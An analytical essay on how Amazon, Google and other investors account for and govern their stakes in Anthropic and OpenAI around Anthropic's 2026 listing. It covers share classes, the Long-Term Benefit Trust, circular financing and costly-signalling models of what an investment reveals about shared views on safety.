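Amazon (2026) reported net income of $62.6bn for the second quarter of 2026, more than three times as much as a year earlier. This included $53.4bn of pre-tax income from outside its normal operations, mainly from its investments in Anthropic. Amazon's entire operating business, including its shops and cloud, earned $27.5bn.

Most of the gain came from "upward adjustments of approximately $50.5 billion" to Amazon's preferred stock in Anthropic, according to Amazon's quarterly filing, quoted by AllMind. Anthropic had sold new shares to investors at a much higher price, and Amazon applied that price to the shares it already owned, without selling any or receiving cash. Amazon also had to record a large tax charge on the increase.

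US accounting rules let a company carry unlisted shares at what it paid for them until someone buys similar shares at a different price. Any gain then appears all at once. Suppose a supplier owns 100 shares that cost $10 each. If the lab sells new ones at $15, the supplier records a $500 gain, even if the shares' value rose mostly over several earlier quarters.

Amazon's results have swung with the value of its stake in Anthropic. It recorded gains of $16.8bn from Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026 and more than $50bn in the second. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that the adjustment to its preferred stock was only $39m in the third quarter, when there was no new funding round. Net income fell back to $20.7bn, even though Amazon's cloud sales were growing at their fastest rate in nearly five years.

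Convertible notes follow different accounting rules. Amazon estimates their fair value every quarter, but companies can generally keep changes in the value of such notes out of net income until they convert or sell them. The estimates involve a good deal of judgement. At the end of September Amazon valued its notes at $146.2bn, while Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5bn.

The notes are a debt for Anthropic, so it recorded their rise in value as a charge of $94.3bn over nine months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that Anthropic's apparent loss of about $80bn in the first half of 2026 came from this revaluation, and that its cash flow was positive. The same rise in Anthropic's share price could therefore be behind headlines about Amazon's record profit and Anthropic's huge loss.

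The listing will probably make Amazon's profit even less steady, because its Anthropic shares now have a daily market price. Amazon holds about 1.9 billion shares, so each $1 change in the share price changes its pre-tax profit by about $1.9bn. In September, Amazon valued its Anthropic preferred stock at about $56 a share on its books. If the shares end the year at the listing price of $83, that stock alone should produce a gain of about $44bn.

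### What the companies must disclose

US securities law required Anthropic to publish its "material" contracts, meaning those important to a reasonable investor. A company may black out terms that are confidential and not material, as Anthropic did with the prices it pays for chips. Those prices would help show whether its investors charge it more or less than they charge other customers.

A listed company must also report transactions above $120,000 with insiders, meaning its directors, its executives and anyone who holds more than 5% of a class of its voting shares. Amazon and Google each own far more than 5% of Anthropic, but their shares have no votes. Cape Fear Advisors found that Anthropic's largest business relationships therefore fall outside the sections of the prospectus on related parties. Anthropic still had to describe the contracts elsewhere, so the main effect is that readers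 have to know where to find them.

The investors must disclose only what matters to their own shareholders, which can be very little for a company as big as Google. Accounting rules require a company to report any customer that brings in at least 10% of its revenue, but the company doesn't have to name the customer. Anthropic's minimum spending with Google is about 4% of the annual revenue of Google's parent, Alphabet. Alphabet's 2026 filings refer to an unnamed "private company".

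Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and counted eighteen relationships, such as a shareholding or a supply contract. The two sides named each other in only four. Tracing money through OpenAI is harder still because it has no public filing. Most of what outsiders know about its contracts comes from its suppliers.

### Whether circular spending inflates demand

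Critics argue that suppliers are partly paying for their own sales. Dean Baker, an American economist, makes this case against Amazon and Alphabet in *Circular Financing Doesn’t End with Nvidia* (2026). He argues that their investments helped Anthropic buy their computing, both directly and because such large backers made other investors more willing to put money in. Baker sees nothing wrong with a company investing in a customer. The worry is that sales paid for in this way are weak evidence of how much computing people want.

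Central banks have raised similar concerns. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that circular financing makes underlying demand hard to judge. The US Federal Reserve counted more than $3tn of future leases, purchase contracts and guarantees that do not appear as debt on the balance sheets of seven large technology companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that bond funds and life insurers hold some of the riskier loans for data centres. 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, cites the Fed's point that investments often accompany guarantees, so a downturn could hurt the large companies far more than their debts suggest.

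Suppliers reply that the money pays for real equipment and that customers are waiting to use it. In July 2026 Jassy said that even $220bn of spending that year would not give Amazon enough capacity to meet demand (Gerut, 2026, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*). AWS had $578bn of orders still to fulfil at the end of September. These orders are weaker evidence of demand than they look, because Amazon owns part of OpenAI and Anthropic, which account for about 43% of the total if it includes the full value of their contracts with Amazon.

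Anthropic's own customers are better evidence. About 80% of its revenue came from businesses, and by April 2026 more than 1,000 of them were each spending over $1m a year, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). In the third quarter Anthropic had revenue of $17.0bn and spent $9.9bn on computing and infrastructure. Revenue covered nearly all of its costs, leaving an operating loss of $567m. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the loss to $5bn of short-term computing.

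The charge was much stronger a year earlier. In the first half of 2025 Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing, so investors must have been paying for much of it. In the first half of 2026 it spent only 55% of its revenue on computing. On Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic had by then raised $141bn and still had about $131bn, so it had hardly needed its investors' money to pay its suppliers. Baker's indirect argument still holds, since the suppliers' early support may have helped Anthropic to reach that point. But it would be wrong to describe Anthropic's purchases in late 2026 as mostly its suppliers' money coming back.

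Anthropic's future purchases are less certain. Commitments of $69.8bn fall due in the year after September 2026, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue, so they would take all of its revenue if it stopped growing. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) notes that Anthropic cannot easily leave its suppliers, even though its customers can leave at any time. However, Anthropic had more than $130bn in cash and short-term investments before the listing, which gives it time to adjust, and its revenue had grown by 47% in a single quarter.

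The most useful figure for settling the dispute would be the share of a lab's computing bill that it pays with money from customers that neither invest in it nor depend on its investors for funds. Rent that Anthropic pays with Broadcom's notes should count as borrowing, even though no cash changes hands. It would also help to know how much of the promised computing the labs use. If Anthropic had to pay Google or Amazon for falling short of a minimum, that would be a clear sign it had ordered more than it needed.

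Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026, and Baker expects demand for its chips to drop sharply if his successor is less willing to finance customers. That may test the critics' case, which would prove overstated if Nvidia cut back its guarantees and sales held up. OpenAI, the largest buyer on AIStockWire's list with $730.4bn of contracts, has no published accounts that could be used to work out how much of the bill its customers pay.

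## What a stake does and does not signal

A company can invest in an AI lab without wanting the same things as the lab. Aranca's *Quarterly Spotlight Corporate Venture Capital Deal Analysis* uses the phrase "strategic alignment" about early 2026, when Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and SoftBank all backed a $122bn funding round at OpenAI. The phrase can mean that two companies have compatible business plans, for example because one sells the computing that the other needs. It can also mean that they agree on how to develop and release AI, including how much testing a model needs and when a lab should withhold one.

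A stake can suggest that an investor and a lab have compatible plans, but it doesn't show that they agree on safety. Amazon has computing to sell and Anthropic needs it, whatever Amazon thinks about safety testing. A supplier also earns more when a lab trains and sells more, so it may lose money if the lab delays a model to make it safer. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that fierce competition may distort the costs and benefits of developing AI responsibly. Investors that profit from a lab's growth face some of the same pressure.

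Public statements don't prove what a stake signals. Microsoft says it is committed to AI that is "transparent, reliable, and worthy of trust", but almost any AI company would say the same. Companies can also announce deals before they are final. Two months after Nvidia and OpenAI announced their $100bn plan, Roytburg (2025) reported that it still hadn't been finalised.

Counting such deals doesn't help much either. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, used a language model to find business relationships in more than 13,000 public documents, which yielded 37,472 links between 4,520 organisations after filtering. They sorted the links into types such as investment, partnership and dispute, but no type covers agreement about how to develop AI. They also warn that press releases can overstate or misrepresent relationships.

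### When an action reveals a hidden trait

Economists use the theory of costly signalling to work out what people's actions reveal about them. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered an employer who cannot tell how productive job applicants are. Education can help the employer tell them apart, but only if less productive applicants need more money, time or effort to get it.

In Spence's example, less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2. Getting y units of education costs the less productive workers y and the more productive workers y/2. Suppose the employer assumes that anyone with at least 1.5 units of education is more productive, and pays them 2 and everyone else 1. A less productive worker who got the education would keep 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the lower wage of 1. A more productive worker would keep 2 − 0.75 =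 1.25, which is more. Only the more productive workers get the education, so the employer's assumption is right. If education cost everyone y/2, they would all get it, and the employer couldn't use it to tell them apart.

Buying shares in a lab can fail as a signal for the same reason. Suppose a company can pay $100m for shares it expects to be worth $150m. It expects to gain $50m whether or not it agrees with the lab's views on safety, so it will buy either way. The purchase does reveal something about the buyer's commercial expectations, because a company that expected the lab to fail would expect to lose money. Spence notes in a footnote that the cost of a signal can depend on one ability and not another. Similarly, a stake can be a good signal of confidence in a lab's business even if it is a poor signal of agreement with its safety policy.

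A stake is a weaker signal when the investor expects a larger profit. According to Nolan, Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5bn in March 2025 to $965bn about a year later. An investor who expected even a fraction of that rise had enough reason to buy for the profit alone.

Spence's model is about people who look for work too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling. Amazon and Nvidia invest often, so a lab can find out how they treated other companies they funded, and it may learn more from that record than from any one purchase.

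### A worked example

A stake could still be weak evidence of agreement, if companies that share a lab's views are somewhat keener to invest in it. Bayes' rule shows how much an observer should change their mind. Suppose the observer starts out thinking there is a 0.5 probability that a company is aligned with the lab, meaning that it shares the lab's views on safety and release. Suppose also that an aligned company would invest with probability 0.8 and any other company with probability 0.6. If the company invests, the probability that it is aligned becomes:

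(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.70 ≈ 0.57

In other words, out of 100 such companies, 50 are aligned, and 40 of those invest. Of the other 50, 30 invest. The observer therefore sees 70 investors, 40 of which are aligned.

These probabilities are invented, but they show that the rise is so small because most companies that don't share the lab's views would invest anyway. If only 10% of them would, the probability that an investor shares the lab's views would rise from 0.5 to 0.89. If they were just as likely to invest as aligned companies, it would stay at 0.5. With the original chances of investing, an observer who started at 0.2 would only reach 0.25.

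Repeating the calculation each time the same company buys more shares would be a mistake. Two purchases would raise the probability to 0.64 if each gave separate evidence of the company's views. But if the company bought both times because it expected the price to rise, the second purchase adds almost no evidence.

### Research on corporate investors

Researchers have studied corporate investment for decades, mostly in companies far smaller than today's frontier labs. They have generally measured commercial results such as valuations, patents and takeovers, so their work is more useful for understanding investors' business motives than their views on safety.

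Toby Stuart, Ha Hoang and Ralph Hybels studied the effect of endorsement on 301 young biotechnology firms in the 1990s. Chicago Booth's *Building a Name* reports that firms with prominent partners did better than similar firms without them on measures including how soon they listed and at what value. The effect was much larger for firms that outsiders knew little about. The researchers' model predicted that Monsanto's stake would raise the market value of Invitron, which was less than three years old when it listed, by 91%, while American Cyanamid's stake in the six-year-old Cytogen would add less than 1%.

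This probably applies to Anthropic in 2023, when it was about two years old and outsiders had little to judge it by. By its listing in 2026, it had published detailed accounts and had thousands of business customers, so an investor's name should have mattered much less. The biotechnology study also can't fully separate the effect of a partner's reputation from that of its practical help. Amazon and Google gave Anthropic both well-known backers and computing power.

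Labs can now endorse their suppliers, too. AMD's shares jumped when it announced a deal with OpenAI in October 2025, and Axios' *OpenAI delivers Midas touch to AMD as AI economy booms* (2025) describes the deal as a sign to the market that AMD was keeping pace in AI. By December, however, Fortune (2025) was describing links to OpenAI as more of a drag on share prices, because investors had become worried about debt and circular deals. Shareholders were judging OpenAI's finances in both months, so neither reaction is strong evidence of what AMD thought of OpenAI's safety policy.

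A corporate investor may take a start-up's technology for its own use. *Swimming with Sharks* (Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt, 2008) examined this risk using data on 4,077 funding rounds at 701 American technology start-ups between 1979 and 2003. Start-ups were more likely to take corporate money when they needed a lot of it or needed manufacturing capacity. They were also more likely to do so when they could protect themselves by keeping their technology secret or waiting until a later round. The need for money had the largest effect, and strong patent protection had no clear effect.

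In an interview for the same study, a former head of the computer maker Sun's venture arm said that the interests of a corporation and a start-up are "seldom, if ever, aligned". Corporate investors often preferred not to have a board seat, because a director's duty to the start-up could conflict with the investor's own strategy. One entrepreneur wanted to limit such investors to an advisory or observer role so that the board could still meet without them.

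Much of this carries over to frontier labs. They need computing in the way that earlier start-ups needed factories, and an ordinary investment fund cannot supply it. A lab may therefore accept a supplier's money because it badly needs computing, rather than because it trusts the supplier's judgement. But the average funding round in the study was about $4m, while Anthropic raised $65bn in May 2026 alone. A lab that several large companies want to fund can also bargain for better protection than most start-ups could.

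A third group of studies covers what investors learn. Gary Dushnitsky and Michael Lenox found that companies that put more money into start-ups also produced more patents, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Investing added most to a company's value when the aim was to learn about new technology. The link with patents doesn't prove that the stakes caused them, since inventive companies may invest more. In *When do firms undertake R&D by investing in new ventures?*, Dushnitsky and Lenox (2005) found that companies invested more when they had more cash and were better able to absorb outside knowledge.

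Large technology companies fit that description, but they break another pattern in this research. Dushnitsky compared 258 start-ups with 74 corporate investors and found that a deal was less likely when their products could replace each other, which gave the start-up reason to fear that the investor would copy it. Anthropic took money from Amazon and Google even though both build competing models, probably because few other companies could provide so much computing power.

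Companies may also lose interest in start-ups once they no longer need their help. Ma's *The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital* follows 381 corporate venture units that American companies launched between 1980 and 2006. Companies tended to launch them after their own innovation declined and to stop making new investments when it recovered. The median unit lasted about four years. If investors in frontier labs follow the same pattern, Amazon's interest in Anthropic could depend partly on how well its own Nova models do. But Amazon also earns money by renting computers to Anthropic, which gives it a reason to stay that most companies in Ma's sample lacked.

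Compatible business plans can also result from the investment. The OECD's *What is corporate venture capital and why does it matter?* (2026) covers 240 corporate investment programmes and more than 44,000 start-ups. After a corporate investment, start-ups filed fewer patents than similar ones with ordinary venture funding, although other inventors cited their patents more often. This may be because start-ups adapt their work to the investor's products and do less independent research. *Corporate Venture Capital, Value Creation, and Innovation*, an earlier paper by Chemmanur, Loutskina and Tian, found that corporate investors helped start-ups innovate more, so the effect may have changed over time or depend on which companies the researchers include.

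Patents are a poor measure of what frontier labs do because labs keep many of their methods secret. The OECD's explanation is still a useful warning. If a lab adapts its software to an investor's chips, the two companies will look well matched a few years later, even if they had little in common when they signed the deal.

### Rival labs, rival models and sales

An investor's behaviour after it buys a stake is often better evidence of its views than the purchase. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia each back both OpenAI and Anthropic, and an investor cannot agree with both labs where they disagree about safety or release. A simpler explanation for these investments is that the three companies sell computing or chips to both labs and expect both to become more valuable.

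The worked example can also cover a company that invests in rival labs. Suppose that a company that shares one lab's views would also invest in that lab's main rival with probability 0.3, while an investor without those views would do so with probability 0.6. When the observer learns that the company has backed both labs, the probability that it shares the first lab's views falls from 0.57 to 0.40, which is below the 0.5 the observer assigned before either investment.

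But investors may have good reasons to back several labs. A company can be sure that AI will matter and unsure which lab will do best. PitchBook, a financial data company, took Amazon's April 2026 deal with Anthropic as a sign that the winners in AI were "still to be determined". Backing several labs can then show serious commitment to AI, though it is poor evidence of loyalty to any one lab. An investor that cares about safety might also want to support practices that all the labs share, such as testing models before release.

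Companies that keep investing in a technology through a slump give better evidence of long-term interest than those that buy shares at the peak. In 2000 more than 300 large corporations put over $16bn into start-ups, according to Knowledge at Wharton, but by 2003 the yearly total had fallen to slightly over $1bn. Boeing and Dell gave up their venture programmes, while DuPont, Johnson & Johnson and IBM kept investing. Investors in frontier labs have not yet been through a similar slump.

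S&P Global (2024) noted that Microsoft, Amazon and Google wanted to compete in models and applications as well as computing infrastructure, while investing widely in AI start-ups. Google decides for itself how to test and release Gemini, which competes with Anthropic's models, so those decisions are much better evidence of its views on safety than its shares in Anthropic are.

An investor's advice is also harder to interpret when the investor sells a rival model. Google might urge Anthropic to delay a new version of Claude because it is worried about safety, or because it wants more time to sell Gemini. It might urge a quick release to raise the value of its stake in Anthropic or to increase its cloud sales. Observers would need to know whether Google applied the same standard to its own models.

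Selling shares in an AI lab is weak evidence of what an investor thinks about the lab's approach to safety. When SK Telecom raised the possibility of selling its Anthropic shares, it had a large profit to take and data centres to pay for. A company could sell for those reasons even if it fully agreed with Anthropic about safety, or keep its shares in the hope of a higher price even if it disagreed. Keeping shares before the listing was even weaker evidence, because private shares are usually hard to sell. Once an investor is free to sell on the stock market, keeping the shares is more of a choice, though still mostly a financial one.

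### Stronger signals

A better signal of shared views would be a commitment that does a company more harm if it disagrees with the lab. Exclusivity might qualify, depending on who promises it. An investor that promises not to fund any rival lab gives up its hedge, so it will suffer more if it later falls out with the lab it chose. If the lab promises to use only the investor's cloud, the promise restricts the lab and gives the investor a captive customer.

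The lack of an exclusive deal proves little, because labs may not want one. A corporate investor told Katila and colleagues that his company did not ask start-ups for exclusivity, and that hearing this put entrepreneurs at ease. A lab with several suppliers can also better resist pressure from any one of them.

An investor can also commit itself by building equipment that only one lab can use. Suppose a supplier that agrees with the lab about safety expects a 10% chance that they will stop working together, and a supplier that disagrees expects a 30% chance. If the supplier had to find another customer, ordinary equipment would lose $1bn in value and specialised equipment $7bn.

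| Type of equipment | Loss if they part ways | Expected loss if the supplier agrees with the lab | Expected loss if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to rent to others | $1bn | $0.1bn | $0.3bn |
| Built for one lab | $7bn | $0.7bn | $2.1bn |

If the contract would otherwise bring a profit of $1.5bn, both suppliers would build the ordinary equipment, but only the one that agrees with the lab would build the specialised kind, which meets Spence's condition. The signal is weaker if the contract protects the supplier, as Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google and Amazon do. It is also weaker if companies mostly end partnerships over price, because the equipment would then show little more than that the supplier expected a stable business relationship.

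Long lock-ups have a similar weakness. An ordinary lock-up of a few months is almost useless as a signal, because early investors usually have to accept one whatever they think of the company. An investor that volunteered to keep its shares for five years would be taking a real risk, and a bigger one if it expected to clash with the lab. But how hard that is also depends on how soon the investor needs cash, so a rich company could easily accept a long lock-up without caring much about the lab's policies.

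Public support in a dispute can be more revealing, because the dispute may be about safety itself. Suppose a government wants to use a model in a way that the lab refuses to allow. An investor that sides with the lab could lose its own government contracts, and it has little reason to take that risk if it thinks the lab is wrong. It might still side with the lab to protect the value of its shares in the lab, or because it fears that the government will make similar demands of its own business. An investor's motives would be clearer if it publicly supported a lab's decision to hold back a model that the investor had been about to sell, since that decision could reduce both its sales and the value of its shares.

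## What investors can decide through shares and board seats

Shareholders who dislike a company's policy can usually try to replace its leaders, because they elect the board of directors, which hires and can dismiss the chief executive. The largest corporate investors in Anthropic and OpenAI lack this power. Amazon and Google elect none of Anthropic's directors, and Microsoft elects none of OpenAI's.

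Both labs are public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Two directors could disagree in good faith about whether that requires holding back a particular model, so it matters a lot who chooses the directors.

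### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes five classes of shares, three of which carry votes but no claim on profits.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders | Yes | One per share; together 49.9% of general votes |
| N | Strategic investors such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires them |
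| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| F | The founders' company (one share) | None | 50.1% of general votes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Only on certain limited matters |

The founders' company, Founder LLC, always has a majority of the votes on matters that go to shareholders as a whole, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. It has seven members, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. A majority of the members decides how to vote the Class F share, so four people are enough to control it, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*.

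Issuing new shares does not dilute the founders' 50.1% voting share. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep the same say over the Class F vote. If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. The founders lose their 50.1% once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the company for 90 days.

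Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Class A probably has around 9 billion shares in total, so the founders' holdings would add roughly nine percentage points to their combined share of general votes. According to Rijo, Dario Amodei can also vote the shares of two charities, under agreements that the charities can't cancel.

Anthropic planned the extra votes partly to shield its leaders from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. It then asked shareholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's September article *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Investors with voting shares presumably agreed to give up much of their influence.

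### Who elects the seven directors

Until Anthropic's listing, investors with voting preferred shares elected one director, Yasmin Razavi, and ordinary shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). The Long-Term Benefit Trust chose the other four directors. Amazon's preferred shares had no votes, so Amazon had no part in choosing Razavi.

The listing ended the preferred shareholders' separate seat. Shareholders now elect three directors in general votes, and the founders can decide all three elections on their own. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the Trust still elects four, although one of those seats needs an additional approval. Together, the founders and the Trust choose the whole board.

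The Trust is a body of up to five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. In late 2026 it had four:

- Neil Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

Trustees serve one-year terms and can stay on indefinitely. They appoint new trustees by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Shareholders therefore have no direct way to fill the Trust with people who share their views. The founders had more influence at the start because they helped select the first trustees.

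The Trust exercises its power mainly by choosing directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the Trust has no authority over strategy or daily management, so trustees can't order Anthropic to delay a model. They could elect directors who would order a delay, and those directors could replace the chief executive if he refused. Before the listing, Anthropic also had to give the Trust advance notice of certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

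An empty seat can greatly weaken this power. In early October 2026, one of the Trust's four board seats had been vacant since May, which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three by shareholders. Dario Amodei had the right to break most ties. If the two groups had disagreed, the Trust's directors could not have outvoted the others.

### Who can override the Trust

Anthropic never made its Long-Term Benefit Trust fully independent of shareholders. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, objected that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust. It added that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders opposed, and had not published the details of the arrangement.

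Some of those details were still unclear in 2026. Anthropic's pre-listing charter, which set out its share rights, let the company turn the Trust's shares into ordinary ones only if the Trust agreed. loops concluded that any power to remove the Trust without its consent must be in the separate trust agreement, which was secret until Anthropic published it with its October filing.

Gioino (2026) writes in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that in June 2026, before the share classes changed, a large enough majority of investors could end the Trust and remove its directors. As Mowshowitz reads the October filing, the founders and employees together have been able to overrule the Trust since the listing.

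Employees could therefore decide the outcome if the Trust's directors wanted to stop a release and the founders wanted to go ahead. Employees may know more about a model's risks than any outside shareholder, but many also own Anthropic stock and would gain from faster growth. The Class E share pays them nothing, and they lose it if they go to work for a rival.

Amazon and Google have no vote in such a dispute, so they can't form a voting bloc to abolish the Trust. They could still try to persuade founders, trustees or staff, and the founders might listen to a supplier that Anthropic depends on.

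### The votes that Amazon and Google lack

The preliminary filing of 17 November projected stakes of 14.7% for Amazon and 13.7% for Google, slightly more than they ended up with. The companies' voting power would equal these percentages if they held Class A shares instead.

If Amazon's shares were Class A, Google's stayed in Class N and all the remaining capital was Class A, then Class A would make up 100 − 13.7 = 86.3% of the company. Amazon would own 14.7 / 86.3 ≈ 17.0% of Class A. Class A has 49.9% of the general votes, so Amazon would have 0.170 × 49.9% ≈ 8.5% of the general votes.

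| Situation | Amazon's general votes | Google's general votes |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold Class N, as they do now | 0% | 0% |
| Only Amazon moves to Class A | 8.5% | 0% |
| Both move to Class A | 7.3% | 6.8% |
| Only Amazon moves, and the founders are deadlocked | 17.0% | 0% |

Amazon's 8.5% would never be enough to elect a director against the founders. In the last row, however, the Class F votes would follow the Class A votes, doubling Amazon's share of the effective vote to 17%, and Amazon could decide a close election. The non-voting shares therefore matter most if the founders fall out with one another or leave.

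The true figures for Amazon would be slightly higher because other companies also hold Class N shares. SK Telecom's stake is too small for the share class to make much difference. If its shares are Class A, they carry about 0.2% of general votes.

### When Class N shares get a vote

If Amazon sold its whole stake to unaffiliated buyers, the shares would become Class A and carry about 8.5% of general votes. The sale would dilute the votes of other Class A shareholders, while the founders would keep their 50.1%.

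Amazon and Google have some voting rights under Delaware law, which applies because Anthropic is incorporated there. Holders of a class of shares get a separate vote on any charter change that would harm that class's special rights, even if their shares are otherwise non-voting. They also get a separate vote on changes to the shares' face value and, unless the charter provides otherwise, to the number of shares the company may issue in that class.

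Amazon and Google would probably control such a vote because together they own about 3.6 billion Class N shares. The other large holdings that can be traced are 847 million shares in Anthropic's charitable fund and about 193 million that six other suppliers bought at the listing. Amazon and Google could therefore block a change that cut Class N's share of profits or removed its right to convert on a sale.

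This veto would give investors little control over safety policy. In 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against holders of non-voting shares in Fox and Snap, who had wanted a vote on charter changes that protected executives from some lawsuits. The court held that the changes affected a right that all shareholders had, rather than one special to their class. Delaware law doesn't normally give non-voting shares a say on mergers, and even voting shareholders don't get a vote on whether to release a model.

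Shareholders in a listed public benefit corporation can also sue directors for failing to balance profit with the company's public purpose, if together they own at least $2m of stock. SK Telecom owns enough to do this alone. But Delaware law protects directors who have informed themselves, have no conflict of interest and make a decision that a sensible person could approve. An investor would have little chance of winning against directors who delayed a model after studying its risks or released it after careful tests.

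### What the ownership caps do

Amazon's projected stake of 14.7% is consistent with the 12% cap on its note conversions only if the cap is a percentage of a total that includes some potential shares, such as those promised to employees.

The November conversion supports this explanation. Before any notes converted, Amazon's preferred stock was about 1.6 billion shares, already more than 12% of the roughly 13 billion in existence. If the cap had been based on that total, Amazon could not have converted any notes, but it converted some.

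Amazon's 1.9 billion shares after the conversion would be exactly 12% of about 16 billion. Cape Fear Advisors' total of 18.1 billion potential shares includes about 1.5 billion from Amazon's own remaining notes. Without those, the total is about 16.6 billion, of which Amazon owns 11.6%. The contract's exact count may differ a little, but a total that excludes Amazon's remaining notes is consistent with both the cap and the conversion.

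Google's agreement to buy shares at Anthropic's listing also included a cap, according to EconoTimes. If the full purchase had taken Google over an agreed threshold, Anthropic would have sold it fewer shares, and the rest of Google's money would have gone into a note.

These caps limit how many shares a company holds at one time, but not how much it can gain from Anthropic's success. Amazon's remaining notes still rise in value with the share price. Amazon's cap may help it avoid the closer attention that regulators give to larger stakes. The cap doesn't seem to exist mainly to protect Anthropic from Amazon, since Amazon could have waived it for the listing.

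### OpenAI since October 2025

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received about 26% of the business and can appoint and remove every director, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. Microsoft received about 27% but no right to elect directors.

Microsoft used to have an observer seat on OpenAI's board, which let it attend meetings without voting, but gave it up in 2024. Its remaining rights come mainly from its contracts with OpenAI. Mistral has been more open to ASML, which has a seat on its strategic committee.

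Microsoft's percentage stake in OpenAI has probably fallen since the recapitalisation. If OpenAI's $852bn valuation in early 2026 included the $122bn it had just raised, the round would have cut a 27% stake to about 23% for an investor that bought no new shares. Microsoft took part in the round, so its stake may have fallen by less. The Foundation's power over the board doesn't shrink when its percentage stake does.

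The Foundation also has more direct power over safety than Anthropic's Trust. Under OpenAI's procedures, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. OpenAI accepted this in an agreement with California's attorney general, which makes the committee's power harder to remove quietly.

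However, most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that these directors might find it hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who attends the business's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

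### Whether these structures protect safety decisions

In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), lawyers who helped design the Trust trace it to the founders' belief that AI may soon become immensely powerful. Ordinary shareholders might punish directors for giving up revenue to make a model safer, but the trustees don't own shares, so they have no money to lose if a model is delayed.

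Anthropic's structure gives strong protection against that danger. If Google wanted Anthropic to release a model sooner so that Google could sell more computing, it couldn't vote out a director who resisted. A fund that bought every Class A share on the market couldn't either. The structure also protects Anthropic from a rival that might want to slow it down.

The protection is much weaker if the founders want to take a risk. Each founder's Class A shares were worth about $20bn at the listing price, and Anthropic's success could influence their judgement even though each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Anthropic says the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", but public shareholders can't replace them if that turns out to be wrong. The Trust could try to stop them through its four directors, unless the employees took the founders' side.

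Even a united board might not learn of a dispute in time to act. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not found an explicit rule requiring the board to decide on dangerous releases. Mowshowitz doubts the trustees for another reason, calling the Trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". Bernanke can judge whether a company is well managed but would need to rely on others to judge whether a model might help someone build a weapon.

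An override can also be useful. According to Gioino, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School argue that guardians of a company's mission can do damage if nobody can remove them. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, which Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever let independent directors protect the brand's social mission, and in 2021 they announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licence. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever overrode them and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell there.

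Fried saw a similar failure in the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Altman in 2023, which ended with Altman back in charge and most of the directors gone. He preferred Anthropic's design because investors' power to abolish the Trust would discourage trustees from going too far. But he compared only three companies, and Anthropic's Trust had not been through a serious dispute.

Fried was also describing the rules before the listing. Now that the founders and employees hold the override, trustees have less reason to worry about investors and more reason to worry about the people they are supposed to oversee. The change is an improvement if the main threat to safety is pressure from shareholders such as Amazon and Google. If the main threat is that Anthropic's leaders misjudge their own models, the old rules at least left the override with people outside the company, although many of them would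 have wanted faster growth.

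## How contracts give investors influence without votes

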